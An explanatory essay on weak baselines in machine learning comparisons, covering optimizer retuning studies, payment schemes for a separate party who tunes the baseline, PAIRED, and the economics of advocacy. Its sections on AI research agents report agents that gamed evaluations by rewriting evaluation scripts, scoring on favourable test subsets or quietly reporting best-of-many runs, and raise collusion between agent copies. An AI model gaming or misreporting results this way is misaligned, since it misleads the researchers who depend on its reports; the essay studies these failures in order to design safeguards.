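# Having a separate party tune the baseline in machine learning comparisons

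## What is a weak baseline, and who usually tunes it?

Machine learning researchers judge a new method by running it and an established method, the baseline, on the same task and reporting the difference. According to *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on how the field evaluates its methods, a method ordinarily counts as a contribution if it beats earlier work on data it has not seen. The result therefore depends on how well the baseline is set up, and the person who sets it up is usually the one who hopes to beat it.

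A team with a new way of training image classifiers splits its labelled photographs into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data, but every method also has settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters), the weight decay (how strongly each update pulls the parameters towards zero) and the length of the training schedule. One complete choice of these settings is a configuration. To tune a method, the team trains it under many configurations, scores each one on the validation data and keeps the best. It then scores only that configuration on the test data, which played no part in the training or the choice. The team needs this separate test because the best of, say, fifty validation scores is partly due to luck.

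Suppose that the new method, tuned over fifty configurations, labels 84% of the test photographs correctly, while the baseline, run once with settings from an old paper, manages 80%. Write N for the new method's score and B for the baseline's. The margin is N − B, here 4 points. Then a colleague spends a week tuning the baseline and gets it to 83%. The new method is exactly as good as before, and its margin is 1 point. If B\* is the best score that the baseline can reach, the original margin was inflated by

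B\* − B

or 3 points out of 4. A weak baseline is one for which this gap is large. How high B\* lies depends on the search space, the set of configurations that a tuner may try: somebody who may change only the learning rate will hit a ceiling sooner than somebody who may also change the batch size.

The new method can fall short of its own best score, N\*, too, and that error runs the other way. Put together,

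N − B = (N\* − B\*) + (B\* − B) − (N\* − N)

A paper reports N − B, the measured difference between the two methods, but its readers want N\* − B\*, the difference between the methods at their best. The proposer, whoever puts the new method forward, has a strong incentive to shrink N\* − N by tuning the new method well, but little incentive to shrink B\* − B by tuning the baseline.

### The case of AdamW

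Researchers have measured the gap in detail for language model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. An optimizer is the rule that uses each batch of training text to update the model's parameters. AdamW is the default, and dozens of papers have proposed something faster. Ranganath (2026) complains in *Navigating LLM Valley* that these papers differ so much in scale, data and tuning effort that a reader can hardly tell whether a reported gain comes from a better optimizer.

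In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, later revised), Wen, Hall and colleagues retuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW. They trained models of four sizes, from about 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, but tested only a few of the optimizers at the largest size. They used one to eight times the "Chinchilla" optimal amount of training text, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

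They tuned by coordinate descent. For AdamW, they chose a grid of values for each of eight settings and started from a configuration close to the one in the optimizer's original paper. They then varied one setting at a time, holding the other seven fixed, and kept a new value if it cut the validation loss (the model's prediction error on validation text) by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no single change helped. In one AdamW sweep, doubling the warmup (the opening steps over which the learning rate climbs) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

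Sweeps like this take more compute as models grow, so the team ran them in full for six combinations of model size and data, and noted which settings had best values that changed with scale. AdamW had four such settings. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit, had only the learning rate. The team swept just those settings in six further combinations, fitted a power law to all twelve results, and used it to predict configurations for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. They checked the AdamW prediction with one full sweep at that size, and the predicted configuration came within 0.003 of the sweep's best loss.

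The study reports margins as speedups. A rival optimizer has a speedup of 2× if AdamW would need twice as much text to reach the same loss. A common AdamW recipe, taken from OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, sets the peak learning rate at 0.0006. Tuning that one value gave AdamW a speedup of nearly 2× over the untuned recipe, as large as the largest speedup claimed for any new optimizer.

Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW. Against the tuned AdamW, the best competing optimizers achieved a speedup of about 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. The gain at the larger size did not carry over to language benchmarks. After training on the most text, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 over ten benchmarks and the Muon model averaged 66.98.

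A few settings can matter a lot because small changes in loss correspond to large changes in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that loss falls very slowly as compute rises, with an exponent as low as 0.05, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute. By the same calculation, the 1% that the AdamW sweep above gained from two settings corresponds to about 20% of the compute. Mistuning can also reverse a ranking. Wen and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate of SOAP, another of the new optimizers, from its best value eliminated its lead over a rival, MARS.

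They also traced how earlier AdamW baselines came to be weak. Three of them had helped write the paper on the optimizer Sophia, which claimed a 2× speedup over AdamW. The Sophia paper did tune AdamW's learning rate, but its training code did not fully shuffle the text. This made training unstable at high learning rates, so the best rate found was low. With proper shuffling, AdamW tolerated much higher rates, and Sophia had no significant advantage on models under 0.5 billion parameters. The papers on MARS and several other optimizers used a similar AdamW baseline and also reported 2×. The SOAP paper, one of the few to run a separate sweep for the baseline, claimed 1.4×, and the new study measured 1.2× to 1.3×. We would expect this pattern if B\* − B accounts for much of the exaggeration. It does not account for all of it, since some of the earlier papers also compared models partway through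 training, or after training on unusually little text.

The figure of 1.1× is less certain than the finding about weak baselines. Qiu and colleagues think the new optimizers were the ones mistuned at large sizes. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup near 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters under their rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models widen, but the speedup quickly vanished under the wrong rules. The run logs of Wen and colleagues lend this some support. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model on the smallest amount of text, the logs list twenty configurations for AdamW, two for Muon and one for SOAP, so N\* − N may have grown just where the margin shrank. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, a sequel by Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), again puts Muon's gain at about 10% for that model size, but a modified Muon that holds the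 size of each weight matrix fixed keeps 20–30%. The modification changes the method as well as its settings, so this result does not settle the dispute. Still, neither team defends the old 2×, and both get about 1.4× at best for the unmodified optimizers when AdamW is tuned properly.

### Why honest proposers under-tune

The Sophia case involved no bad faith, and most cases probably don't. A team that has spent months on a new method has tuned it along the way, because every debugging run taught them something about its settings. They add the baseline late, often with a configuration copied from an earlier paper, and can only guess which of its settings are delicate. If the new method loses the first comparison, they look for what went wrong, but if it wins, they stop and write the paper. Each of these steps is reasonable by itself, but each leaves B further below B\*.

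Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, described the same thing in information retrieval, the study of search engines, as neural networks were displacing older ranking formulas. He took a recent paper whose neural model scored 0.2971 in average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, on a collection of news articles. The strongest traditional baseline in the paper scored 0.2865. Lin then tuned BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, together with RM3, a technique that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query. On the same data splits, the pair scored 0.2973, slightly higher than the neural model.

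Some of Lin's gain, however, comes from pairing RM3 with a better ranking formula than the paper had used. On a second measure, precision among the first twenty results, the neural model stayed slightly ahead. The paper had also carefully tuned the plain version of its own formula, doing as well as Lin could.

Lin attributed weak baselines to effort and incentives. A carefully tuned baseline, he wrote, "only reduces the 'amount of winning'" of the new method. He said he was alleging confirmation bias, not misconduct. He also argued that good intentions would not fix the problem, because a group that tunes its baselines carefully faces a higher bar for publication than its competitors and publishes less for the same work, so no group gains by going first. He called this a collective action problem and proposed that conference chairs outlaw weak baselines. Such a ban would set a minimum for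 B but give nobody a reason to raise B above it.

Lin cited two papers as evidence and called his essay a personal opinion. Broader evidence comes from reviews such as that of Liao and colleagues, who found that baselines were tuned less carefully than new methods in subfields ranging from graph neural networks to image generators. In recommender systems, a well-tuned older method outperformed newer methods meant to improve on it. In metric learning, where models learn to judge how similar two items are, controlled comparisons found only marginal differences between the best methods. Much of the apparent progress had come from using newer underlying networks and from giving the new methods more trials and computing time for tuning.

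### When an AI agent earns the margin

A human proposer at least has a reputation to protect, and colleagues who may rerun the baseline. The problem gets worse when the proposer is an AI research agent, a language model that writes and runs its own experiments, and its developers train or select it on the margin, N − B. Lowering B by a point then increases the reward as much as raising N by a point, and it is far easier because it takes only a poor configuration rather than a discovery.

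An agent can come to tune baselines badly without intending to. Suppose developers run a hundred agents and keep the ten with the largest margins. If real discoveries are rare and badly tuned baselines are common, most of the ten will have been kept because of a low B. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, would then make bad baseline tuning more likely.

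There is good evidence that agents tend towards easy gains, though it does not yet include a demonstrated case of an agent under-tuning a baseline. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), where the reward was a program's speedup over a reference version, about a third of the programs in an early batch appeared faster only because of a flaw in the timing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes research agents that ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once it was removed. The selection inflated the new method's score, which widens its margin over the baseline just as under-tuning the baseline would. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that try to improve on published research, gives a general warning about such shortcuts.

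Developers can avoid rewarding a model for a low B by leaving B out of the reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers trained language models on the results of experiments the models had proposed. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines the reward for this kind of training as validation accuracy in one task and the reciprocal of validation loss in the other. The model starts from a baseline program and tries to improve it, but making the baseline worse would not increase its reward. Other evaluations do score the improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), for instance, measures agents on a weather-forecasting task by their gain over a starting point. Even when the reward leaves out B, anyone who wants to know whether the agent has found something new still has to compare its score with a B that somebody produced.

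The separate party can be the benchmark's operator. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), the baseline is the code already in the repository. The operators run it themselves, with the same hardware, twelve-hour budget and evaluator as the agent's version, so the agent cannot lower B. But how close B comes to B\* depends on how well the repository's original developers chose their settings. If they chose poorly, the agent can win easily through tuning alone.

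In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), engineers had put four weeks of work into tuning the baseline of a production system by hand. Agents that could change only settings and architecture stalled at 0.98 times the baseline's score. A single agent that could also rewrite the code reached 1.10 times, and a group of agents with separate reviewing and criticizing roles reached 1.82 times. Because further tuning had failed to beat the baseline, the developers could credit the later gains to the code changes. If the baseline had been untuned, some of the gains from tuning would have been mistaken for the result of new ideas.

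It is a lot to ask a proposer, human or machine, to spend four weeks of skilled work on a method it hopes to replace. Under the proposal, a separate party, the advocate, would tune the baseline instead and earn more the stronger it became, so the proposer could widen the margin only by raising N. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly this arrangement, so the evidence has to come from similar ones. The retuning of AdamW is only loosely similar, since the team that did it earned nothing extra if AdamW won.

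## How would a separate party tune the baseline, step by step?

### One round, from the rules to the payment

Suppose a proposer has a new way of training image classifiers. The established method, run with its published settings, labels 78.0% of the test photographs correctly, a starting score we call B0. The new method scores 82.0%, so a paper would usually report a margin of 4.0 points. Now an advocate takes over the baseline, and a referee compares the two methods.

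Before either side starts work, the referee fixes the task, the split into training, validation and test data, the scoring rule and the baseline's code for both sides, then runs the baseline to obtain B0. This preparation can take a lot of work. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which AI agents try to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, and they included a task only after reproducing the published score. They had to add a training pipeline missing from the original release for three benchmarks, and create a validation set from the training data for two others.

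The referee then sets each side's tuning budget and decides which parts of the baseline the advocate may change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells researchers to state the tuning budget and gives the example of 30 validation runs followed by a final test on five held-out seeds. The same numbers will do here, and the advocate may change the baseline's settings but not its code.

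Next, the advocate tunes the baseline over 30 configurations, and the proposer does the same for the new method. Neither side can open the test data. At the deadline, each side hands over one sealed configuration, and the referee opens both at the same time.

The referee trains both methods from scratch five times, with a different random seed each time. A seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the photographs. Averaged over the five runs, the baseline scores B = 81.2 on the test data and the new method scores N = 82.0. The margin is now 0.8 points, so better settings for the baseline account for 3.2 of the original 4.0 points.

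A smaller margin needs a more careful final test. If a configuration's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.32. The old margin of 4.0 points is more than twelve times that error, but the new one is only 2.5 times. Running twenty seeds per side would halve the error but take four times the compute.

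The referee has to run the final test because each side has a reason to inflate its own score. In a pilot study, Zhong's team gave an agent twelve scientific tasks with the original code and data and let it report its own results. On five of them the agent gamed the evaluation, for instance by scoring itself on a favourable part of the test set or rewriting the evaluation script. The team then repaired the tasks, withheld the test data, and had a second agent run the final test and a third audit the work. The audits flagged none of the later runs, although they had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. The team made these changes together, so the result does not show which mattered most. In *FML-bench* (2026), where agents try to improve established baselines on 18 tasks, the benchmark's own software similarly runs the experiments and keeps validation data separate from test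 data.

### Three ways to pay the advocate

At the end of the round, the referee pays the proposer according to N − B. It could pay the advocate B − N, which puts the two sides in strict opposition, or B − B0, the improvement in the baseline alone. Or it could pay the advocate a fixed bonus, say 10 units, if the baseline wins and nothing otherwise.

| Payment to the advocate | Pay when B = 81.2 and N = 82.0 | Gain from raising B to 82.2 | Gain from lowering N to 81.0 |
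|---|---|---|---|
| B − N | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B − B0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 if B > N, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An honest advocate has the same reason to tune under B − N as under B − B0, because

B − N = (B − B0) − (N − B0)

and tuning the baseline does not affect the last term. In the example, −0.8 = 3.2 − 4.0. But under B − N a point taken off the new method is worth as much to the advocate as a point added to the baseline, and it may be easier to get. The advocate could tie up computers that both sides share, or press the referee for a short training schedule when the new method needs a long one.

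Strict opposition also makes the advocate's income depend on how good the new method is. An advocate who tunes very well against a very good method earns less than one who tunes lazily against a poor method. When the new method is better, the payment is usually negative, so few people would take the job without a fixed fee. A fee of 5 units would turn the −0.8 into 4.2 without changing the incentives.

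Paying B − B0 avoids these problems. It also lets the referee commission the tuning before any new method exists and use the result against every later proposer. But an advocate who can influence the starting score, B0, gains by keeping it low, so the referee should measure it first. Even an honestly measured B0 may be so low that the advocate earns most of the money by fixing one obviously bad setting and very little for the last few tenths of a point, which take the most trials.

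A bonus for winning is simple and often costs nothing, but it can lead the advocate to stop tuning too early. Suppose the advocate has tuned the baseline to 79.5 and believes it can reach 81.5 at most, then learns that the new method is scoring about 82. More trials would cost money and could not win the bonus, so the advocate stops. The referee then reports a margin of 2.5 instead of the 0.8 that further tuning would have left. This error is likely to be largest when the new method is good, which is when readers most want to know how good it is. An advocate who is comfortably ahead also has no reason to continue. One who is slightly behind may prefer a configuration whose scores vary widely between seeds, since a lucky average could win.

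The referee could also reward careful work instead of a high score. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes something close to this for AIDE, an agent that searches through possible programs for a machine learning task. A language model grades the tuning in each program from 0 to 3. Low grades lower a program's standing throughout the search, while high grades raise it only in the later stages, so that the agent explores widely before it tunes intensively. An advocate rewarded for such grades would gain from looking thorough, whether or not the baseline improved. The referee can score the baseline without a judge, so B − B0 seems the better default where the referee can measure B0 itself.

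### Who could serve as the advocate?

The baseline's original authors know which of its settings are delicate, and their reputation gives them a reason to tune it well. But they may want the new method to fail regardless of what the referee pays them, so paying them based on B − B0 would not remove their motive to harm it. Many baselines are also so old that their authors now work on other things.

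A rival team brings a new perspective and up-to-date skills. Proposers might object to showing unpublished work to competitors, but an advocate needs only the baseline's code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used a similar arrangement. Two human researchers spent seven days on four existing methods for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and recovered 23% of the available performance gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. A separate party had set the baseline, but Anthropic mentions no reward for making it strong, and the agents probably had many more working hours. The difference between 23% and 97% is too large to dismiss, but some of it may be due to the extra effort.

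In an open competition, many teams would tune the baseline at once, and they are unlikely to all miss the same good configuration. But the best of fifty validation scores is partly luck, so the referee needs test data that no entrant has used. A single prize for first place also has the same problem as the bonus for winning, because a team that expects to come second has no reason to keep tuning.

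Another AI model would be cheaper and could repeat the work for every new proposal. Current agents may be better suited to tuning than to proposing methods. *MLS-Bench* (2026) reports that agents are stronger at tuning parameters and polishing existing code than at proposing and validating new methods. In the testbed of Zhong and colleagues, tuning was the most common kind of change by Claude Opus, Codex and Gemini, even though the agents were free to invent. But the agents in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* that could change only settings and architecture ended just below a baseline that had taken four engineer-weeks to tune by hand.

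The closest existing experiment comes from Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They collected prediction tasks from 36 studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method, and asked Claude Opus 5 to build a baseline for each task. The model wrote a single script, which could run for up to 30 minutes without a graphics processor or pretrained weights. The researchers kept the test labels outside the model's container and graded its predictions themselves. They made five attempts per task and measured the strength of each baseline as

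(baseline − trivial) / (published method − trivial)

where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always guessing the most common class. A strength of 1 means that the baseline equals the published method.

The median strength across tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the published score. The 95.5% is less impressive than it looks, because an untuned baseline can come close to it. If a trivial rule scored 10.0 in the image example, the untuned baseline at 78.0 would have a strength of 94%, and the tuned one at 81.2 would have 99%. The twelve ties and wins are better evidence that some of the published margins were inflated. However, Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with the scores in the papers and did not rerun the published methods under the same budget. The model produced no usable predictions in 23 of 180 attempts, so a referee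 who relied on such an advocate would need to keep B0 as a fallback.

The model was not quite an advocate in the sense used here, because the prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, nothing rewarded the model for a strong one, and it chose its own kind of predictor instead of tuning a given method. A short search in October 2026 found no published proposal to reward a separate party for strengthening the baseline in research by AI agents. Current benchmarks tend to stop before tuning the baseline. *AI4AI-Bench*, for example, runs the repository's code as it stands, so B is the same as B0.

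If the proposer is itself an AI agent, the referee could have a second copy of that agent tune the baseline, so that equal shortfalls cancel. If each copy stops 1.5 points short of its method's best score, the margin is exactly right although both scores are too low. But the copies also share habits. If the agent never tries a long warmup, a baseline that needs one will fall further short of its best score than a new method that doesn't, and the errors will no longer cancel. Two copies may also collude more easily than two unrelated agents would.

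### Who moves last?

In ordinary research, the baseline is set first and the proposer then works on the new method. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an agent keeps editing its code until it surpasses the baseline. Such an agent could stop at 78.1 if the baseline were 78.0, but would have to keep working if the baseline were 81.2. If its method's true score were also 81.2, it could keep trying variants until one beat the baseline by luck.

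If the advocate goes last, it has the advantage instead. It knows the score to beat is 82.0 and can decide how hard to work based on that. It can also read the new method's code and borrow from it. Borrowing may improve the comparison. If the new method's learning-rate schedule helps the baseline just as much, then part of the gain came from the schedule rather than the new idea.

Ellington's team effectively let the baseline builder move last, because the task documentation that the model read stated the published score in most cases. In two longer, five-hour runs, the model used published scores to estimate its performance on the hidden test data. A target score can therefore reveal information about the test even when the model can't access the labels.

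The advocate may have less use for the paper behind that score. On nine tasks, the same team compared baselines that the model built with and without the text of the original study. Median strength fell from 0.88 to 0.83 without the text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nine tasks are too few to rule out a real loss, and the model's training data may have included some of the papers. Still, the result suggests that hiding the new method from an advocate would weaken the baseline only slightly.

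With sealed submissions, neither side can make changes after seeing the other's result. Each side can publish a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. Sealing also weakens the main objection to a bonus for winning, because an advocate who doesn't know N cannot be sure that the contest is lost. But each side gets only one attempt, so a crash or a badly chosen learning rate affects the result, and neither side learns that its opponent found something it missed. A trial run on the validation data before the deadline would at least catch the crashes.

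Alternating rounds give each side a chance to respond. The advocate posts 81.2, the proposer answers with 82.0, the advocate finds another 0.3 points, and so on until the budget runs out. Both methods should end closer to their best scores, which is what readers want to compare. The referee must post only validation scores, because if it posted test scores, both sides would soon be tuning on the test data. One side still has the advantage of the last turn. In a loosely related setup, *Agon* (2026) trains two language models on the same problems. One model answers first, and the other sees a summary of that answer before responding. The models swap these roles at every step, so neither keeps the advantage over thousands of problems. Swapping can't even out a single comparison of two methods, because it has only one last turn.

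The referee can combine the two formats by running a fixed number of open rounds on validation data and then taking sealed final submissions. How much the format matters depends on the payment rule. An advocate paid B − B0 earns the same whatever the proposer's score N is, so seeing N gives it no reason to stop early. The proposer, paid N − B, would still gain from going last.

### PAIRED, a precedent in which a second learner sets the standard

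Using an opponent's score as a stand-in for the best possible score has a precedent in reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to find its way through mazes designed by another program. If they rewarded the designer whenever the agent failed, it built unsolvable mazes, and the agent learned nothing. They wanted mazes in which the agent scored far below the best achievable score, a difference called regret.

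Computing regret requires the best achievable score, which is usually unknown, just as B\* is. The team's method, PAIRED, therefore trains a second agent in the same mazes. This agent is the antagonist, and the one that the researchers care about is the protagonist. Training repeats four steps:

1. The designer builds a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
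4. The designer and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

In an impossible maze, both agents fail, so the difference is zero and the designer gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot yet solve. The researchers then tested the protagonist in mazes drawn by hand. It succeeded in 40% of trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Agents trained against a designer rewarded only for making them fail succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. A second learner's score was therefore good enough to guide training, but the test did not show how close that score came to the true maximum, which a referee would need to know to measure a margin.

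PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, which would be unfair in a comparison of methods. In the image example, with five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.5, using the baseline's best seed instead of its average would add about 0.6 points to its score and shrink the margin from 0.8 to 0.2. A referee should use the average across seeds for both methods.

PAIRED also offers the only evidence found on two of the payment rules. The antagonist's usual reward corresponds to B − N. Dennis and colleagues also tried rewarding each agent for its own score alone, which gives the same incentive as B − B0 because B0 is a constant. Agents rewarded this way learned to solve more complex mazes. The researchers suspected that the difference in scores was too noisy a signal, since half of it depended on an opponent that the agent could neither observe nor control. But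 the settings they chose for the hand-drawn maze tests used the difference. The experiment also changed the reward for both agents at once, so it does not isolate the effect on the antagonist. It gives at most weak support for paying for improvement alone.

A failed trial of PAIRED illustrates more clearly the risk of paying a referee according to the margin. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dennis's team tried the method on a simulated robot, with the designer applying forces to the joints as the robot moved. The designer appeared to tell the two agents apart, and it made the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, which both the designer and the antagonist were rewarded for. The researchers never established how the designer recognized the agents. In their published robot experiment, both agents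 received the same forces, and the designer chose those forces without seeing what the robot was doing. A referee should earn nothing from the margin and should fix the test conditions before seeing either submission.

Training an antagonist also takes a lot of compute. *PACE* (2026) recounts how a later method, Prioritized Level Replay, dropped the antagonist for efficiency and instead revisited mazes where the agent's own attempts suggested it had more to learn. A referee cannot take this shortcut, because runs of the new method do not show how well the baseline could do.

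The most serious limitation is that the antagonist may stop improving. According to *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), when the designer and the antagonist fail to coordinate, the protagonist only has to become as good as the antagonist, and training stalls if the antagonist gets stuck. Dennis's team tried to prevent this by using whichever agent in a group was currently doing best. Both versions they tested did worse than a fixed antagonist, apparently because the designer could no longer coordinate with the antagonist. A baseline comparison should have no such coordination, so this result is only weak evidence against hiring several advocates and keeping the best configuration. If a single advocate got stuck at 79.5, the proposer would have a margin of 2.5 points, and no one could tell from the scores that the baseline could have reached 81.2.

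## Why use a partisan instead of a neutral tuner?

A referee who worries that an advocate will cheat or get stuck might prefer to hire one neutral expert to tune both methods. Courts face a similar choice between an adversarial procedure, in which each side gathers evidence for its own case, and an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral investigator looks into both. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) began an economic literature on why a decision maker who only wants the truth might do better to hire two partisans, even though a neutral investigator seems easier to trust and avoids duplicate work.

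### Why a neutral investigator may stop halfway

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument as a choice between policy A, policy B and the status quo. There may be a good reason to adopt A, a good reason to adopt B, both or neither, and finding out takes effort. The decision maker should adopt a policy if evidence turns up only for that policy, and keep the status quo if evidence turns up for both or neither.

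The argument has four steps:

1. The decision maker cannot verify an investigator's effort or evidence well enough to write either into a contract, so pay can depend only on the decision.
2. Evidence for A and evidence for B cancel. Finding both leads to the same decision, and so the same pay, as finding nothing.
3. A single investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look into the other.
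4. Two advocates with a bonus for one side each do not have this problem, because neither has to search for evidence against their own bonus.

Suppose that, in this model, looking into one side takes 1 unit of effort and turns up evidence with probability 0.4. A single investigator gets a bonus if the decision is A or B and nothing for the status quo. Looking into A alone earns the bonus with probability 0.4. Looking into both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, since evidence for both sides cancels, and this has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search adds only 0.08 to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 units to justify the extra unit of effort. With a bonus of 12.5, the investigator expects to earn 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 units for 2 units of work.

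If w is the bonus, K the effort and x the chance of success, the condition for a second search is

x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K

At x = 0.5 the second search adds nothing to the chance of a bonus, so no bonus is large enough to motivate it. A bonus for the status quo would not help either, because an investigator who does nothing would be certain to get it.

An advocate for A wins when their search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A bonus of about 4.2 units for winning therefore gives each advocate expected earnings of about 1 unit, enough to cover the effort. The pair costs 2 units instead of 6 and investigates both sides just as thoroughly.

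### Does the argument apply to a baseline?

The first step fails for baselines, because the referee can run a configuration, measure its score and pay for it directly. Suppose that a neutral tuner raises the baseline by 3 points and then raises the new method by 3 points too. The margin ends where it began. If the tuner's pay depended on how far the margin had moved, the second discovery would wipe out the reward for the first. But the referee could instead pay

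(B − B0) + (N − N0)

where N0 is the new method's starting score. The tuner would then earn 6 points and would have good reason to look for both improvements.

Not every neutral tuner works under a contract like that. Academics who retune other people's methods do it partly to publish, and their chances of publishing depend on what they find. A team that improves both methods by 3 points and confirms the old margin has much less to report than one that overturns a well-known result. Once a team has found a large gain for the baseline, tuning the new method equally well can only make the result less striking. Such an incentive could produce the imbalance in the run logs of Wen and colleagues, which list far more configurations for AdamW than for Muon in one of the largest settings. But the team also had an innocent reason for the imbalance, because it was relying on its fitted formula at that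 size.

Even when the referee can pay for findings, partisans may be cheaper. *Partisan Advocates* (Chulyoung Kim, 2014) extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information an agent provides as well as on the decision. It concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones and that the decision maker prefers partisan advocacy to the alternatives. The lower cost seems plausible for a baseline's developers, who would do some of the work for the sake of their reputation. It is less obvious for a contractor or an AI model with no prior attachment to either method.

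The referee also has to motivate a neutral tuner to work hard. A flat fee won't do this, because the referee can check from a log that the tuner ran 30 configurations but not whether they were worth running. The referee can't pay for an accurate margin either, since nobody knows N\* − B\*. The remaining option is to pay for the scores, but a neutral tuner with a single budget may then neglect one method. If the new method gains 0.2 points per trial and the baseline gains 0.1, a tuner paid according to the sum of the scores will spend nearly every trial on the new method, so the baseline can end up weak even if the tuner is unbiased. Separate budgets and payments for the two methods would prevent this, but a tuner who works on the baseline under its own budget and earns B − B0 has the same incentives as an advocate.

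The model's assumption that the two causes are independent also fits baselines poorly. A longer warmup or a better way of augmenting the photographs may help both methods, in which case two advocates do the same work twice. Oytana's *Les coûts des expertises judiciaires dans les procédures inquisitoire et accusatoire* allows for such overlap in a framework close to that of Dewatripont and Tirole, and finds that a neutral procedure has lower expected costs than an adversarial one when giving more of the work to one expert saves a lot of effort. Suppose getting the training code to run and learning the quirks of the data take three days, and tuning each method takes two more. One neutral tuner needs seven days, while two advocates need ten between them. The referee can save most of the extra three days by preparing working code for both sides, which it should do anyway to make the comparison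 fair.

Partisanship is also less dangerous here than in a courtroom. A lawyer can make a weak case look strong by leaving out contrary evidence, but a baseline's poor configurations don't count against it, because its strength is the best score it can reach. An advocate who presents only the best of 30 configurations is therefore doing what the referee wants. If the referee retrains that configuration and tests it on unseen data, the score is a lower bound on B\*, apart from random error.

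### When one side can see the other pulling ahead

Beniers and colleagues wanted to explain why advocates often work one after the other. In European budget negotiations, for instance, spending ministries first argue for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. They split the search into two periods. If A's advocate finds evidence in the first period, B's advocate can at best restore the status quo. B's advocate will keep searching only if advocates are also paid when the status quo is kept, but then an advocate can sometimes be paid for doing nothing.

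Their formulas can be used to estimate how much this costs. Suppose each policy has a good reason behind it with probability 0.8. A period of searching costs 1 unit and finds an existing reason half the time. An advocate stops after finding evidence, so the expected effort is 1.6 units. If each side sees the other's evidence as soon as it is found, the decision maker must pay 6 units for a win and 3 for the status quo to keep both searching, and each advocate expects to earn 3 units. If the evidence is revealed only at the end, a bonus of 7.5 units for a win is enough, and expected earnings fall to 1.8 units. Seeing the other side's progress therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 units that an advocate earns beyond the cost of effort.

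This is another reason for sealed submissions if the advocate earns a bonus for winning. The problem does not arise if the advocate is paid B − B0. In the model, having the advocates take turns also solves it, because the decision maker can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first one found. But taking turns either makes the process longer or leaves each side less time to search.

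### What an advocate may hide

The advocates in this model cannot forge or conceal evidence. Other economists have dropped that assumption and come to less favourable conclusions. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet let both parties misrepresent evidence at a cost. The two parties never both testify, and neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. Emons and Fluet find that whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure is better depends on the circumstances. Dur models political advisers who may manipulate information, and finds that competition between them makes them less willing to produce it.

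An advocate cannot fake a score that the referee measures, but can withhold other information. An advocate for AdamW would have gained by reporting the shuffling fault that held it back in the Sophia comparison. If the same fault had held back Sophia instead, an advocate who earned B − N would have gained by keeping quiet, and one who earned B − B0 would have had no reason to report it. An advocate might also find a data-augmentation trick that helps both methods and submit it only with the baseline.

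Opposing interests help reveal some of this. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier model by Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in which interested parties can conceal information but not alter it. A decision maker who simply believes what they disclose is more likely to learn the facts if the parties want different things, because one may want to reveal what another hides. In the Sophia example, the proposer would have a strong reason to look for a fault that was hurting the new method's results.

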